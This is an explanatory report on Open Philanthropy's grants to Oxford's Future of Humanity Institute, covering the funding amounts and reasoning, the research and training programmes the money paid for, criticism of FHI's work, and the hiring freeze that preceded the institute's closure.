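# Open Philanthropy's Grants to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

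## What did Open Philanthropy give the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it. Its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and other fields. They worked on large questions about humanity's future, especially existential risks, meaning events that could wipe humanity out or destroy its long-term potential. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), which controlled its hiring and accounts. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

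Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, became FHI's main funder in 2017 with a grant of about $2 million. In 2018, it awarded a package worth up to £13.4 million over three years. Counting a small grant in 2016 and several later ones, it recorded about $20.4 million in grants to the institute.

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), three months after the 2017 grant to FHI, but remained closely linked to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy usually says it "recommended" a grant, and Good Ventures lists many of the same grants as its own. That is why the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) names both organisations as donors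 of the 2018 money. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), after all of its grants to FHI.

### FHI's money before 2017

Oxford set up FHI for only three years. The first funds came from James Martin, the donor behind the Oxford Martin School, which supports interdisciplinary research at the university. The fullest account of this early period is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024). According to the report, the Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. For 2012 to 2014, it provided another £1.2 million for work on long-range technological change, and a private donor added £225,000.

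The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for a joint project. Insurers across the industry relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe risk, and Amlin wanted to know whether this shared reliance could cause many insurers to fail together. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which fits a total of a little over £4 million. The breakdown leaves out research grants, such as the European Union's money for an early project on human enhancement, so FHI's income was somewhat higher. FHI was still small, with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

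Funding grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. By early 2017 FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants.

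### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the exchange rate of the time) in general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, the savings not tied to any particular project, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. It planned to spend the remaining £620,000 or so on new junior staff.

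If FHI spent £1 million a year, its old reserves would have lasted about four months and the new ones about sixteen. The larger reserves mattered because academic grants arrive irregularly. With a year's money in hand, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, and could keep researchers on between grants. Most of the 2017 grant was therefore a reserve, and much of its value would come from money that FHI did not have to spend.

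In September 2016, Open Philanthropy had given FHI £88,922 ($115,652) to hire Piers Millett to work on biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous outbreaks of disease) and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy explained in a separate notice, also titled *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), that it thought of this and the larger grant as a single grant, which it had split for logistical reasons. Together they come to about £1.71 million.

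### The 2018 awards

The 2018 funding was much larger and came on different terms. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the notice for July 2018, describes a series of awards totaling up to £13,428,434 over three years. The money was for work on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and on macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future.

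Open Philanthropy named the three largest parts but did not give an amount for each. One funded a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI. This became the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two-year posts at the institute. Another paid to keep and recruit biosecurity researchers. The third did the same for the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which studied how governments and companies should manage AI. Allan Dafoe had come to FHI to establish GovAI in 2017, and the 2017 grant had already helped fund part of it.

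The University of Oxford announced the gift in October 2018 and called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty. It said the gift would cover the costs of the Research Scholars Programme until 2021 and fully fund the studies of up to eight graduate students.

Sandberg remembers Open Philanthropy's funding as "generous and unrestricted". That is accurate for the 2017 grant but less so for the 2018 awards, which had stated purposes and a condition. The purposes covered so much of FHI's research that they can hardly have been a burden, but the condition was more serious. FHI announced that £6 million was an up-front commitment, "with the rest contingent on hiring". More than half of the possible total therefore depended on FHI filling posts, which it could not do without the Faculty. In 2020 the Faculty began to restrict the institute's hiring.

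Accounts of the 2018 awards give several easily confused sums. The £13.4 million is the most that Open Philanthropy would pay if all the hiring went ahead. Oxford's £13.3 million is the same maximum at an earlier date. Good Ventures' version of the notice, with revisions up to September 2019, gives the maximum as £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy's own version, revised again in December 2020 and January 2021, gives a maximum exactly £100,000 higher.

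Open Philanthropy records the size of the grant as $12,250,810, which is the amount it had committed by January 2021. This figure looks closer to the ceiling than it was because it is in dollars and the ceiling is in pounds. Open Philanthropy's other sterling grants connected with FHI imply exchange rates of between $1.22 and $1.33 to the pound. At those rates, the commitment was worth between £9.2 million and £10 million, or roughly 70 to 75% of the ceiling. The remaining amount, about £3.4 million to £4.2 million, was still conditional.

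The revisions also show roughly when the commitment grew. Good Ventures' version already shows $12,066,809.93 committed, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has the same figure without the cents. So Open Philanthropy had committed well over the initial £6 million by September 2019, within about a year of the announcement and before the Faculty's restrictions began. After that the commitment rose by only $184,000. These figures don't show what FHI spent, and Sandberg reports that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

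These were very large sums for an institute of FHI's size. Spread evenly over three years, the maximum comes to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's annual rate of spending in early 2017. The up-front £6 million alone comes to £2 million a year, twice that rate. The maximum was also about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI in its first eleven years.

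### The full list of grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund FHI after 2018, mostly to bring in younger researchers. The table lists every grant Open Philanthropy records under the institute's name, and includes amounts in pounds where Open Philanthropy published them.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Recipient named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Hiring Piers Millett for biosecurity | $115,652 (£88,922) | FHI |
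| March 2017 | General support: reserves and junior staff | $1,995,425 (£1,620,452) | FHI |
| July 2018 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | $12,250,810 committed (ceiling £13,428,434) | FHI |
| February 2020 | New doctoral posts | $939,263 | FHI |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 (£1,298,023) | FHI |
| 2021 | Early-career research programmes, over two years | $3,121,861 | FHI, via the University of Oxford |
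| 2021 or later | Survey of economists | $30,000 | FHI |
| 2021 or later | Administrative and operational costs | $400,000 | FHI, via Effective Ventures Foundation UK |
| **Total from 2017** | | **$20,323,583** | |
| **Total with 2016** | | **$20,439,235** | |

The dates for the last two grants are inferred from the order of the list, which runs from newest to oldest. The 2018 awards make up 60% of the total. The three grants for doctoral students and early-career researchers add another $5.6 million, or 28%. A committee at Open Philanthropy reviewed these three proposals and set each amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy revised the amount for the doctoral posts in October 2020. The May 2020 grant was formally two grants, which Open Philanthropy reported as one sum. The smallest grant paid for a survey of economists on how likely global growth was to speed up significantly,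 as described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute Economist Survey*.

In six of the eight cases in the table, Open Philanthropy named only FHI as the recipient. But FHI was part of the university and kept its money in an account within the Faculty, so a grant to the institute would ordinarily pass through Oxford's administration. Open Philanthropy said so explicitly for the 2021 grant. It instead paid the $400,000 for administrative costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. This presumably let FHI pay for some of its operations without going through the Faculty's accounts.

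The total also leaves out some money that benefited FHI but that Open Philanthropy listed under other names. For example, a gift of about $430,000 (£323,646, according to Good Ventures) listed under the University of Oxford paid for research on the global politics of AI that Dafoe led at FHI.

Other grants paid for offices. Two, worth $776,271 together, went to the university and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. According to Open Philanthropy, they supported a new building that the charity would share with FHI and two other research organisations. Another £1.5 million ($1,835,390) went to Effective Ventures Foundation for office space in Oxford, which Open Philanthropy said was for FHI and also used by several other groups. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* dates that award to December 2022, well into the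 hiring restrictions.

These related grants add up to about $3 million. Including them all would bring Open Philanthropy's support to about $23.5 million, but that total overstates FHI's share because other organisations used the same offices.

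## Why did Open Philanthropy make the grants, and what worried it?

Open Philanthropy explained its support for FHI in detail only once, on the page it published with the 2017 grant. It published a few sentences about the 2018 awards, which could total eight times as much. The 2017 page is therefore the best guide to the funder's hopes and doubts.

Nick Beckstead was the grant investigator both times, meaning the staff member who examines a proposed grant and argues for or against it. He had a doctorate in philosophy and had once worked at FHI.

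### The case in 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He saw at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Few people were working on the dangers, and he wanted more institutions to study strategy and policy. He cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of existing work on strategy. Karnofsky also thought philanthropy was well suited to supporting young fields slowly and steadily, which meant choosing groups "based largely on their leadership and mission" rather than their immediate plans.

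The case for FHI started with its leader, Nick Bostrom. According to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead considered him a particularly original and insightful thinker on AI, global catastrophic risks and technology strategy. Beckstead also rated *Superintelligence* as FHI's most significant output and the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He hoped the grant would increase Bostrom's output, which he counted among its key potential benefits.

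Beckstead was also impressed by the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's other researchers. He saw their values as close to those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. This counted in FHI's favour because Open Philanthropy wanted to strengthen the movement as well as reduce the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy also valued FHI's collaboration with Google DeepMind on technical safety problems because it regarded DeepMind as one of the leading AI developers.

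Open Philanthropy called FHI a "shovel-ready" opportunity. Karnofsky had used the term for grants that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. He saw few of these in AI, and Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff time than of money, so part of FHI's appeal was that it was easy to fund. FHI was also shovel-ready in the usual sense, since it already had a director, a staff and a research programme and could start work as soon as the money arrived.

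Finally, Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and track record on strategic questions about AI. That was a good reason to support FHI, but it also reflected how few groups worked on these questions.

Most of the money was for reserves, so that FHI could hire and keep people without waiting for the next academic grant. Suppose, for example, that a researcher costs £60,000 a year. A firm three-year offer then commits FHI to spending £180,000, which is more than half of its old reserves but only about a seventh of the new ones.

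### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy's first concern about FHI was that junior researchers worked without much attention from a "principal investigator", the senior figure who guides a typical research group. It accepted that independence could have benefits, but thought the researchers might choose better projects or carry them out better with more guidance. Bostrom wanted his staff to have this freedom. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) recounts that he told the journalist Tom Ough he had tried to find brilliant people and let them work with as few distractions as possible.

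Open Philanthropy's second concern was that the effect of extra money might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that it would grow much more slowly than the budget. Open Philanthropy thought Bostrom was responsible for a substantial share of FHI's most important work, but his own work already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance.

Suppose a hypothetical institute spends £1 million a year and produces 100 units of valuable research, 70 from its director and 30 from the other staff. A donor then provides another £1 million a year, which the institute uses to double the number of other staff. If the director's output stays the same and the new staff are as productive as the existing ones, the total rises to 130 units, so doubling the budget increases research output by 30%. If the new staff get less guidance and are only two-thirds as productive, the total is 120.

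The second million could still be worth giving, depending on how those 20 or 30 units compare with what the money could do elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy knew of no similar group to fund instead. The example also shows why Beckstead cared so much about Bostrom's own output. In the first version, making the director 43% more productive would add as much as doubling the rest of the staff. Open Philanthropy did not explain how a grant would make someone who already had funding that much more productive. Perhaps it hoped to spare him some fundraising.

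The remaining two concerns were about expertise. FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. Its technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology also seemed somewhat limited, which could make its work less credible or cause it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy was more hopeful about the technical gap because some of FHI's recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning, and it expected Piers Millett, whose post it had already funded, to provide expertise in biosecurity.

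FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* lists a grantee's discomfort as one reason the funder might hold back detail. The funder's private assessment of FHI may have been harsher than the published one, though nothing public shows that it was.

Open Philanthropy also set itself six questions for later:

- Whom has FHI hired, and what have they produced?
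- What is the most important research by FHI's staff?
- Have the additional reserves been useful, and if so, how?
- How are the collaborations with AI companies going?
- Has FHI succeeded in winning other grants?
- What has Millett produced at FHI?

These questions are mostly about results. None directly concerns FHI's relations with the university or the supervision of junior researchers, which was Open Philanthropy's first reservation.

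### A much shorter explanation in 2018

Beckstead could not have had many results to go on when he investigated the 2018 awards. In October 2017, in Robert Wiblin's interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he said he mostly did not know how his grants had gone. Nearly all of them were less than 18 months old, and he expected to know more in a couple of years. He was talking about his grants in general, but the first large grant to FHI was only seven months old. The 2018 awards came nine months after the interview and probably rested more on a judgement of FHI's people and plans than on any results from the 2017 funding.

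Open Philanthropy published the amounts, the purposes and the condition on hiring, and mentioned its earlier grants. It didn't explain why it made these grants or state any reservations. Yet the worry about diminishing returns was more pressing at this scale, because Bostrom's time would not grow with the budget.

The programmes Open Philanthropy chose match its 2017 concerns quite well. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Allan Dafoe could each lead a group of younger researchers, so that less depended on Bostrom. GovAI would build FHI's policy experience, and the biosecurity money would pay for more specialists. Open Philanthropy may have intended the grants partly to remedy the weaknesses it had found, but it published no such reasoning.

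Open Philanthropy also published nothing, in either year, about whether the Faculty could or would let FHI hire at the planned rate, though its staff may have discussed the Faculty at length in private. In 2018 it made part of the money conditional on "successful hiring", so it clearly saw that posts might stay empty. It did not say whether it was worried about a shortage of good candidates, delays in the university, or both.

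### Why Open Philanthropy published less

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants be longer than 1 paragraph?* argues for longer explanations of the funder's large grants in general, on the grounds that outsiders cannot check reasoning they cannot see. It singles out Open Philanthropy because the funder makes the vast majority of grants aligned with effective altruism.

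Karnofsky explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it would still do so for many. His main reason was that explaining its decisions had become more work, because they increasingly relied on specialist knowledge and long private conversations that were hard to write down. Two of his blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined the argument.

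Karnofsky also thought the benefits of public write-ups had shrunk. General readers could not see the full case, so most of the useful criticism came from people who already knew the field. Write-ups could also do harm in controversial areas such as AI, where he expected some people to see Open Philanthropy as alarmist and others to see it as obsessed with technology. Programme officers no longer wrote one document for both internal and public use, so the public version had become extra work for other staff.

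Karnofsky distinguished Open Philanthropy from GiveWell, which has to show its reasoning because it asks the public to follow its recommendations. Open Philanthropy aimed to give well and to share what it learned. He argued that people therefore needed to understand its general thinking and major choices, but did not need an account of every grant.

This is a reasonable defence of short pages for routine grants, but a weaker one for the 2018 awards, which look like a major choice. Open Philanthropy wrote the detailed 2017 page six months after announcing the new policy, so the policy didn't rule out a fuller account. Size could also be a reason to write one. Open Philanthropy explained its $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security because the grant was its largest in biosecurity. The maximum for FHI was about the same, also over three years. Open Philanthropy could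 reply that it had laid out the case for FHI only 16 months earlier, but that was a case for adding to a small institute's reserves, and it doesn't settle whether the institute should grow several times larger.

### The committee

Open Philanthropy offered even less new argument for the grants of February and May 2020, which funded doctoral posts and the Research Scholars Programme. In nearly identical words, it stated that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, and that it had set the amount by aggregating a committee's judgements. These grants and the 2018 awards total about $14.8 million, and the only detailed public account of the pros and cons behind them is a single page from March 2017.

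Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations helped set the size of the grants. Members read material from the applicants, met to discuss it, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget between several grantees. They could also vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to get the final amounts. It preferred an average to a majority vote because this left room for individual judgement. A member who thought highly of FHI could raise its grant without persuading the others. The final figure may therefore match nobody's view of the right amount, which makes it hard to justify publicly.

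Open Philanthropy created the committee because it found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in effective altruism, and to understand them well enough to hold them to account. It admitted that it was overseeing and vetting these organisations less than it would have liked. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. A donor might have made this mistake by taking the size of the 2018 awards as proof of close scrutiny. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two grantmaking teams.

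### Beckstead's earlier job at FHI

Beckstead told Wiblin that he had spent a summer at FHI while writing his dissertation. His first job after the doctorate was as a research fellow at FHI, where he stayed for almost two years before Open Philanthropy recruited him in about 2014. His dissertation, on the importance of shaping the far future, took up arguments he had found in Bostrom's work.

Neither grant page now mentions that he had worked at FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* may explain why. Investigators must disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also included these disclosures in its public write-ups. It then generally stopped, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and removed most of the old ones. The March 2017 page may therefore have included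 a disclosure that Open Philanthropy later deleted. By July 2018, Open Philanthropy no longer published such disclosures by default.

Wiblin mentioned Beckstead's job at FHI when introducing him, so it was publicly known. There is no public record of what Beckstead disclosed internally or whether anyone without ties to FHI reviewed his judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires investigators to disclose ties that overlap with their grantmaking, including ties to former employers. The legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw. It is unclear whether the same rules applied in 2017 and 2018.

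Open Philanthropy defended such connections by arguing that many of its investigators knew their fields well because they had worked in them, and that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. The 2017 page gives this argument some support. A former fellow was well placed to notice how little supervision junior researchers received, and the page includes this criticism. But the page's highest praise, for Bostrom and his book, is presented as Beckstead's personal opinion. It is not an independent assessment, because Beckstead had worked for Bostrom and built on his ideas.

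## What did the institute do with the money?

Apart from the reserves, most of the money was for hiring and training people, and FHI grew quickly. Sandberg says it peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Staff fitted desks into every available space, and people had to stand at research meetings. Researchers could now set up their own groups and run them largely as they wished.

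Under Dafoe, GovAI became the largest of these groups. It worked on a problem that technical research cannot solve alone, because even if researchers learn how to build safe AI, companies and governments still have to choose to do so.

The biosecurity team studied how advances in biotechnology could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. It also attended United Nations meetings on biological weapons. In early 2020 it noticed the coronavirus outbreak and advised colleagues to prepare to work from home.

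The doctoral students FHI funded came from subjects such as law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. They gave FHI some expertise that it struggled to hire. Sandberg recalls that senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were nearly impossible to arrange.

### The Research Scholars Programme

FHI started the programme because it could not find enough of the people it wanted. Sandberg said that plenty of people were interested in its jobs, but candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics. Cotton-Barratt gave another reason in Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). He argued that academic careers push young researchers towards established questions, which already have grants, supervisors and interested peers. Someone who chooses an important but neglected question waits longer for recognition.

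*Research Scholars Programme*, the Future of Humanity Institute's guide for applicants, describes how the programme worked. Scholars received a salary and spent most of their time on projects they chose. Four times a year, they could work on a six-week project under a supervisor. The second year included a larger project of three to six months. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and had quarterly reviews with an advisory board that the scholar chose. All scholars had to do some research, but they could also teach, advise governments or set up new organisations.

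FHI wanted curious people early in their careers who thought quantitatively and cared about long-term consequences. It expected most of them to have a technical background but set no firm degree requirement. It warned that the programme might not suit people who already knew what they wanted to work on, or who preferred detailed management.

About 150 people applied for the first intake, of whom nine (6%) started, and about 250 applied for the second, of whom ten (4%) started. These figures come from the discussion below *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, a 2020 post by the programme's project manager. One of the selectors recalled that just under half of the successful applicants were people nobody on the committee had known beforehand. The programme therefore reached beyond FHI's existing circle, though many scholars already had some connection to it.

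The post also quotes about 11 of the 19 scholars. They valued their freedom most, but several found it difficult. One had underestimated how hard it would be to manage their own work, and a philosopher missed having senior colleagues who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy had noticed the same weakness among FHI's junior researchers in 2017, and the advisers and reviews had not entirely fixed it. Another scholar felt the programme had helped "much more with personal growth and 'soft skills'" than with their career or impact. The project manager selected some of the answers and warned that they were probably not representative.

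The Research Scholars Programme was fairly expensive. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, the May 2020 grants, about £1.3 million, were for hiring future scholars, and FHI planned to take eight in the next intake. If all the money was for those eight, it came to about £162,000 each over two years, including any overheads.

Ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and eight shared their plans in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three took or kept jobs at FHI: Cassidy Nelson as acting co-lead of the biosecurity team, Chris van Merwijk in AI safety, and Max Daniel as a manager of the scholars' programme. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to do a doctorate at Oxford and became an FHI affiliate. Carina Prunkl joined Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, Ashwin Acharya joined a research centre on emerging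 technology, and Xavier Tierney began a master's degree in economics. Ozzie Gooen won $200,000 to run his own research organisation. Most of the eight stayed in or near FHI's fields, as the programme had hoped, but four of them remained at FHI as staff or affiliates.

### Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions

By 2025, Open Philanthropy had not added any answers to the page listing its six questions about the 2017 grant. Other sources help answer some of them. The questions about new staff and important research need longer answers than the other four.

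Sandberg's report does not discuss whether the larger reserves were useful. They probably mattered most in the 16 months before the 2018 awards, which gave FHI much more money and made it less dependent on academic grants.

The public evidence of FHI's work with AI companies is mostly joint publications. In 2016, before the main grant, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and FHI's Stuart Armstrong published a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. A workshop FHI organised led to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. DeepMind also helped fund Bajgar's doctorate.

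The Leverhulme Trust was also funding FHI in March 2017, alongside its earlier academic grants. Sandberg mentions many small donations from the public in later years, but no large new research grant from anyone except Open Philanthropy. FHI may have had less reason to apply for other grants once it had the 2018 awards.

Piers Millett co-wrote a 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, which examined how true and useful findings could also help someone cause harm. He also contributed to a 2019 submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry and to *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. All three had several authors, so they do not show how much of the work was his.

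### Some of the research

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) set out questions for a new field about how AI might develop, how states and companies would compete over it, and what good governance would look like. Sandberg credits GovAI and this agenda with giving the field a name and a plan. An agenda proves little by itself, but GovAI soon produced more specific work.

One example is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. The timing matters because a company loses little by making the promise while such profits are unlikely, but would have much more to lose once it had earned them. The proposal's weakness is that it has no effect unless companies adopt it.

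Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) challenged a picture of AI that Bostrom's book had made famous. Many safety researchers imagined a single, very intelligent system pursuing its own goals. Drexler argued that many tasks do not need such a system. Companies could instead build many specialised AI services, which together could bring the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the risks. Sandberg believes the report anticipated many later developments. That is easier to defend for chatbots than for the agents that companies have since built to carry out long tasks on their own. The report also shows that FHI's staff could openly disagree with the director's best-known work.

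Owain Evans studied how to make AI systems truthful. With two research scholars, he helped create a test of truthfulness that major developers still use, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. (*Asterisk*, the magazine that published the article, receives funding from Open Philanthropy.) The test includes questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A model that has learned to imitate human writing may repeat these mistakes, so the test can reveal a problem that an ordinary quiz would miss.

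The most immediately practical work was Jan Brauner and colleagues' study of measures against COVID-19, published in *Science*. They used data from 41 countries, which had introduced different measures at different times, to estimate how much each measure slowed the virus. Closing schools and universities and limiting gatherings to ten people had large effects, while stay-at-home orders added comparatively little. Sandberg writes that the study became one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*. He gives no figures, and this is very unlikely to be true of academic citations, though he may have meant mentions in the news and on social media.

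### What the grants can take credit for

The grants deserve most credit for what they paid for directly, including research scholars, doctoral students, biosecurity staff and part of GovAI. But some of the results would probably have happened anyway, because a programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty selects people who would often do well elsewhere.

The programme more plausibly changed what some of them worked on. Prunkl, for example, had a doctorate in the philosophy of physics. She told Times Higher Education that it was hard to change research focus after a PhD, and that the programme had given her the freedom to think about what interested her.

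Open Philanthropy probably paid for some of the work on the truthfulness test and the COVID-19 study, since research scholars worked on both. But Evans was already working on AI safety at FHI before the 2018 awards, and the COVID-19 study had 19 authors. Drexler had been at FHI since 2011 and might well have written his report without the grants.

The grants contributed less to FHI's most famous work. *Superintelligence* came before the grants and was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk for general readers, came out in 2020 but had several funders. FHI lists seven books on its website, four of them from before 2017. Several of its best-known ideas are also older than the grants. One is the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that a harmful action becomes more likely when many well-meaning people can each take it alone,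 because only one of them has to misjudge it.

Ough, in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), thinks AI governance would still have developed if FHI had never existed, but that the world would have had less expertise and would have recognised the dangers of AI more slowly. His judgement covers all 19 years of FHI's work. The effect of the grants must be smaller, because FHI was already well established when Open Philanthropy became its main funder.

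### Influence and later careers

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which has continued to operate since FHI closed. Sandberg regards it as one of the leading institutions in its field, and Ough believes it helps shape how society manages AI. Neither measures its influence, and Sandberg was a colleague of its founders.

Some more concrete evidence shows FHI's access to governments. Sandberg names eight researchers whom the UK parliament invited to speak. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in 2021. Research scholars advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its AI strategy. These examples show that officials listened to FHI, but not how much they changed their policies as a result.

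Ough reports that dozens of former FHI staff now work at leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. The best-known cases are not always good evidence that the grants made a difference. Jan Leike, for example, was already working with FHI's safety researchers in 2016. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, and later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

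Fin Moorhouse is a more relevant example because he was a research scholar. By 2025 he had joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Some of FHI's older staff also stayed in related fields. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and Sandberg joined a new institute for futures research in Stockholm.

### Criticism of the research

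Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and might have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She mainly objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers. She thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce many risks at once.

Ough illustrates Cremer's point with pandemics. People worried about existential risk often support better protective equipment, which limits the damage after an outbreak begins. Cremer's approach would focus more on factory farming, which makes new diseases more likely. According to Ough, FHI usually replied that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institute. This is a fair answer about priorities, but it does not address Cremer's claim that much of the existing research was poor.

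Others have questioned whether FHI followed normal academic standards. Sandberg accepts that its approach was not designed to earn academic rewards. He says FHI favoured building new fields and, once it had found something important, "a form of advocacy". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

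FHI's guide to its Research Scholars Programme lists 15 pieces of research that the institute was proud of. Going by their descriptions, only five appeared in academic journals. The others include preprints, blog posts, a magazine article and a submission to parliament. FHI deliberately left the list incomplete and meant it to show different kinds of success, so it is not a fair sample of the programme's research. *Archived Papers* lists *Reframing Superintelligence* among FHI's technical reports, a series for papers that FHI considered too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal.

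This approach made sense for subjects that did not yet have suitable journals or many expert reviewers, but it gave outsiders fewer ways to tell good work from bad. Some of FHI's work never reached outsiders. In 2019, staff listed things that could destroy the institute. One suggestion, that "too much of the research ends up on private Google docs", received ten votes, while the most popular received 15.

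Seth Baum, who works at another institute that studies catastrophic risks, gave Ough a more favourable view. He thought FHI's predictions about a single, all-powerful AI looked out of date, but he praised Bostrom and his colleagues for backing up their public prominence with significant research.

### Sandberg's lesson about funding

Sandberg concludes from FHI's successes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topics is more valuable than "big funding". For example, Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and five years later its chapter on AI had grown into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. A funder who held him to the original plan might have prevented that.

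The 2017 grant fits this advice better than the 2018 awards, which were much larger and came with a condition. But FHI could hardly have paid for a two-year training programme and a large governance team without a lot of money. Sandberg also writes as someone whose institute received the grants, and most recipients would prefer fewer restrictions.

FHI gave its own staff less security, usually hiring them on contracts of two or three years and offering an extension to about 30% of them. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates when dismissing people at Oxford was almost impossible.

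## Why did Oxford close the institute, and what happened to the unspent money?

FHI's staff were also on short contracts, so it would lose most of them within a few years if it could not replace those who left. It lost the freedom to hire in 2020 and closed in 2024.

Most of what is known about those years comes from people who worked at FHI. Oxford has released only short statements. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a statement it had already issued.

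### From the freeze to the closure

In late 2020, according to Ough, the university stopped FHI from taking on new staff or research scholars and froze its fundraising. Sandberg attributes the freeze to the Faculty, so it is unclear who made the decision. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to hire, but never regained its earlier freedom.

GovAI, the largest team, left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's administrative restrictions. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter that criticised how Bostrom ran the institute.

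By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. The Faculty then lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publicise an email he had sent to a futurist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology that repudiated it. He wrote in the apology that whether genes contribute to such differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology.

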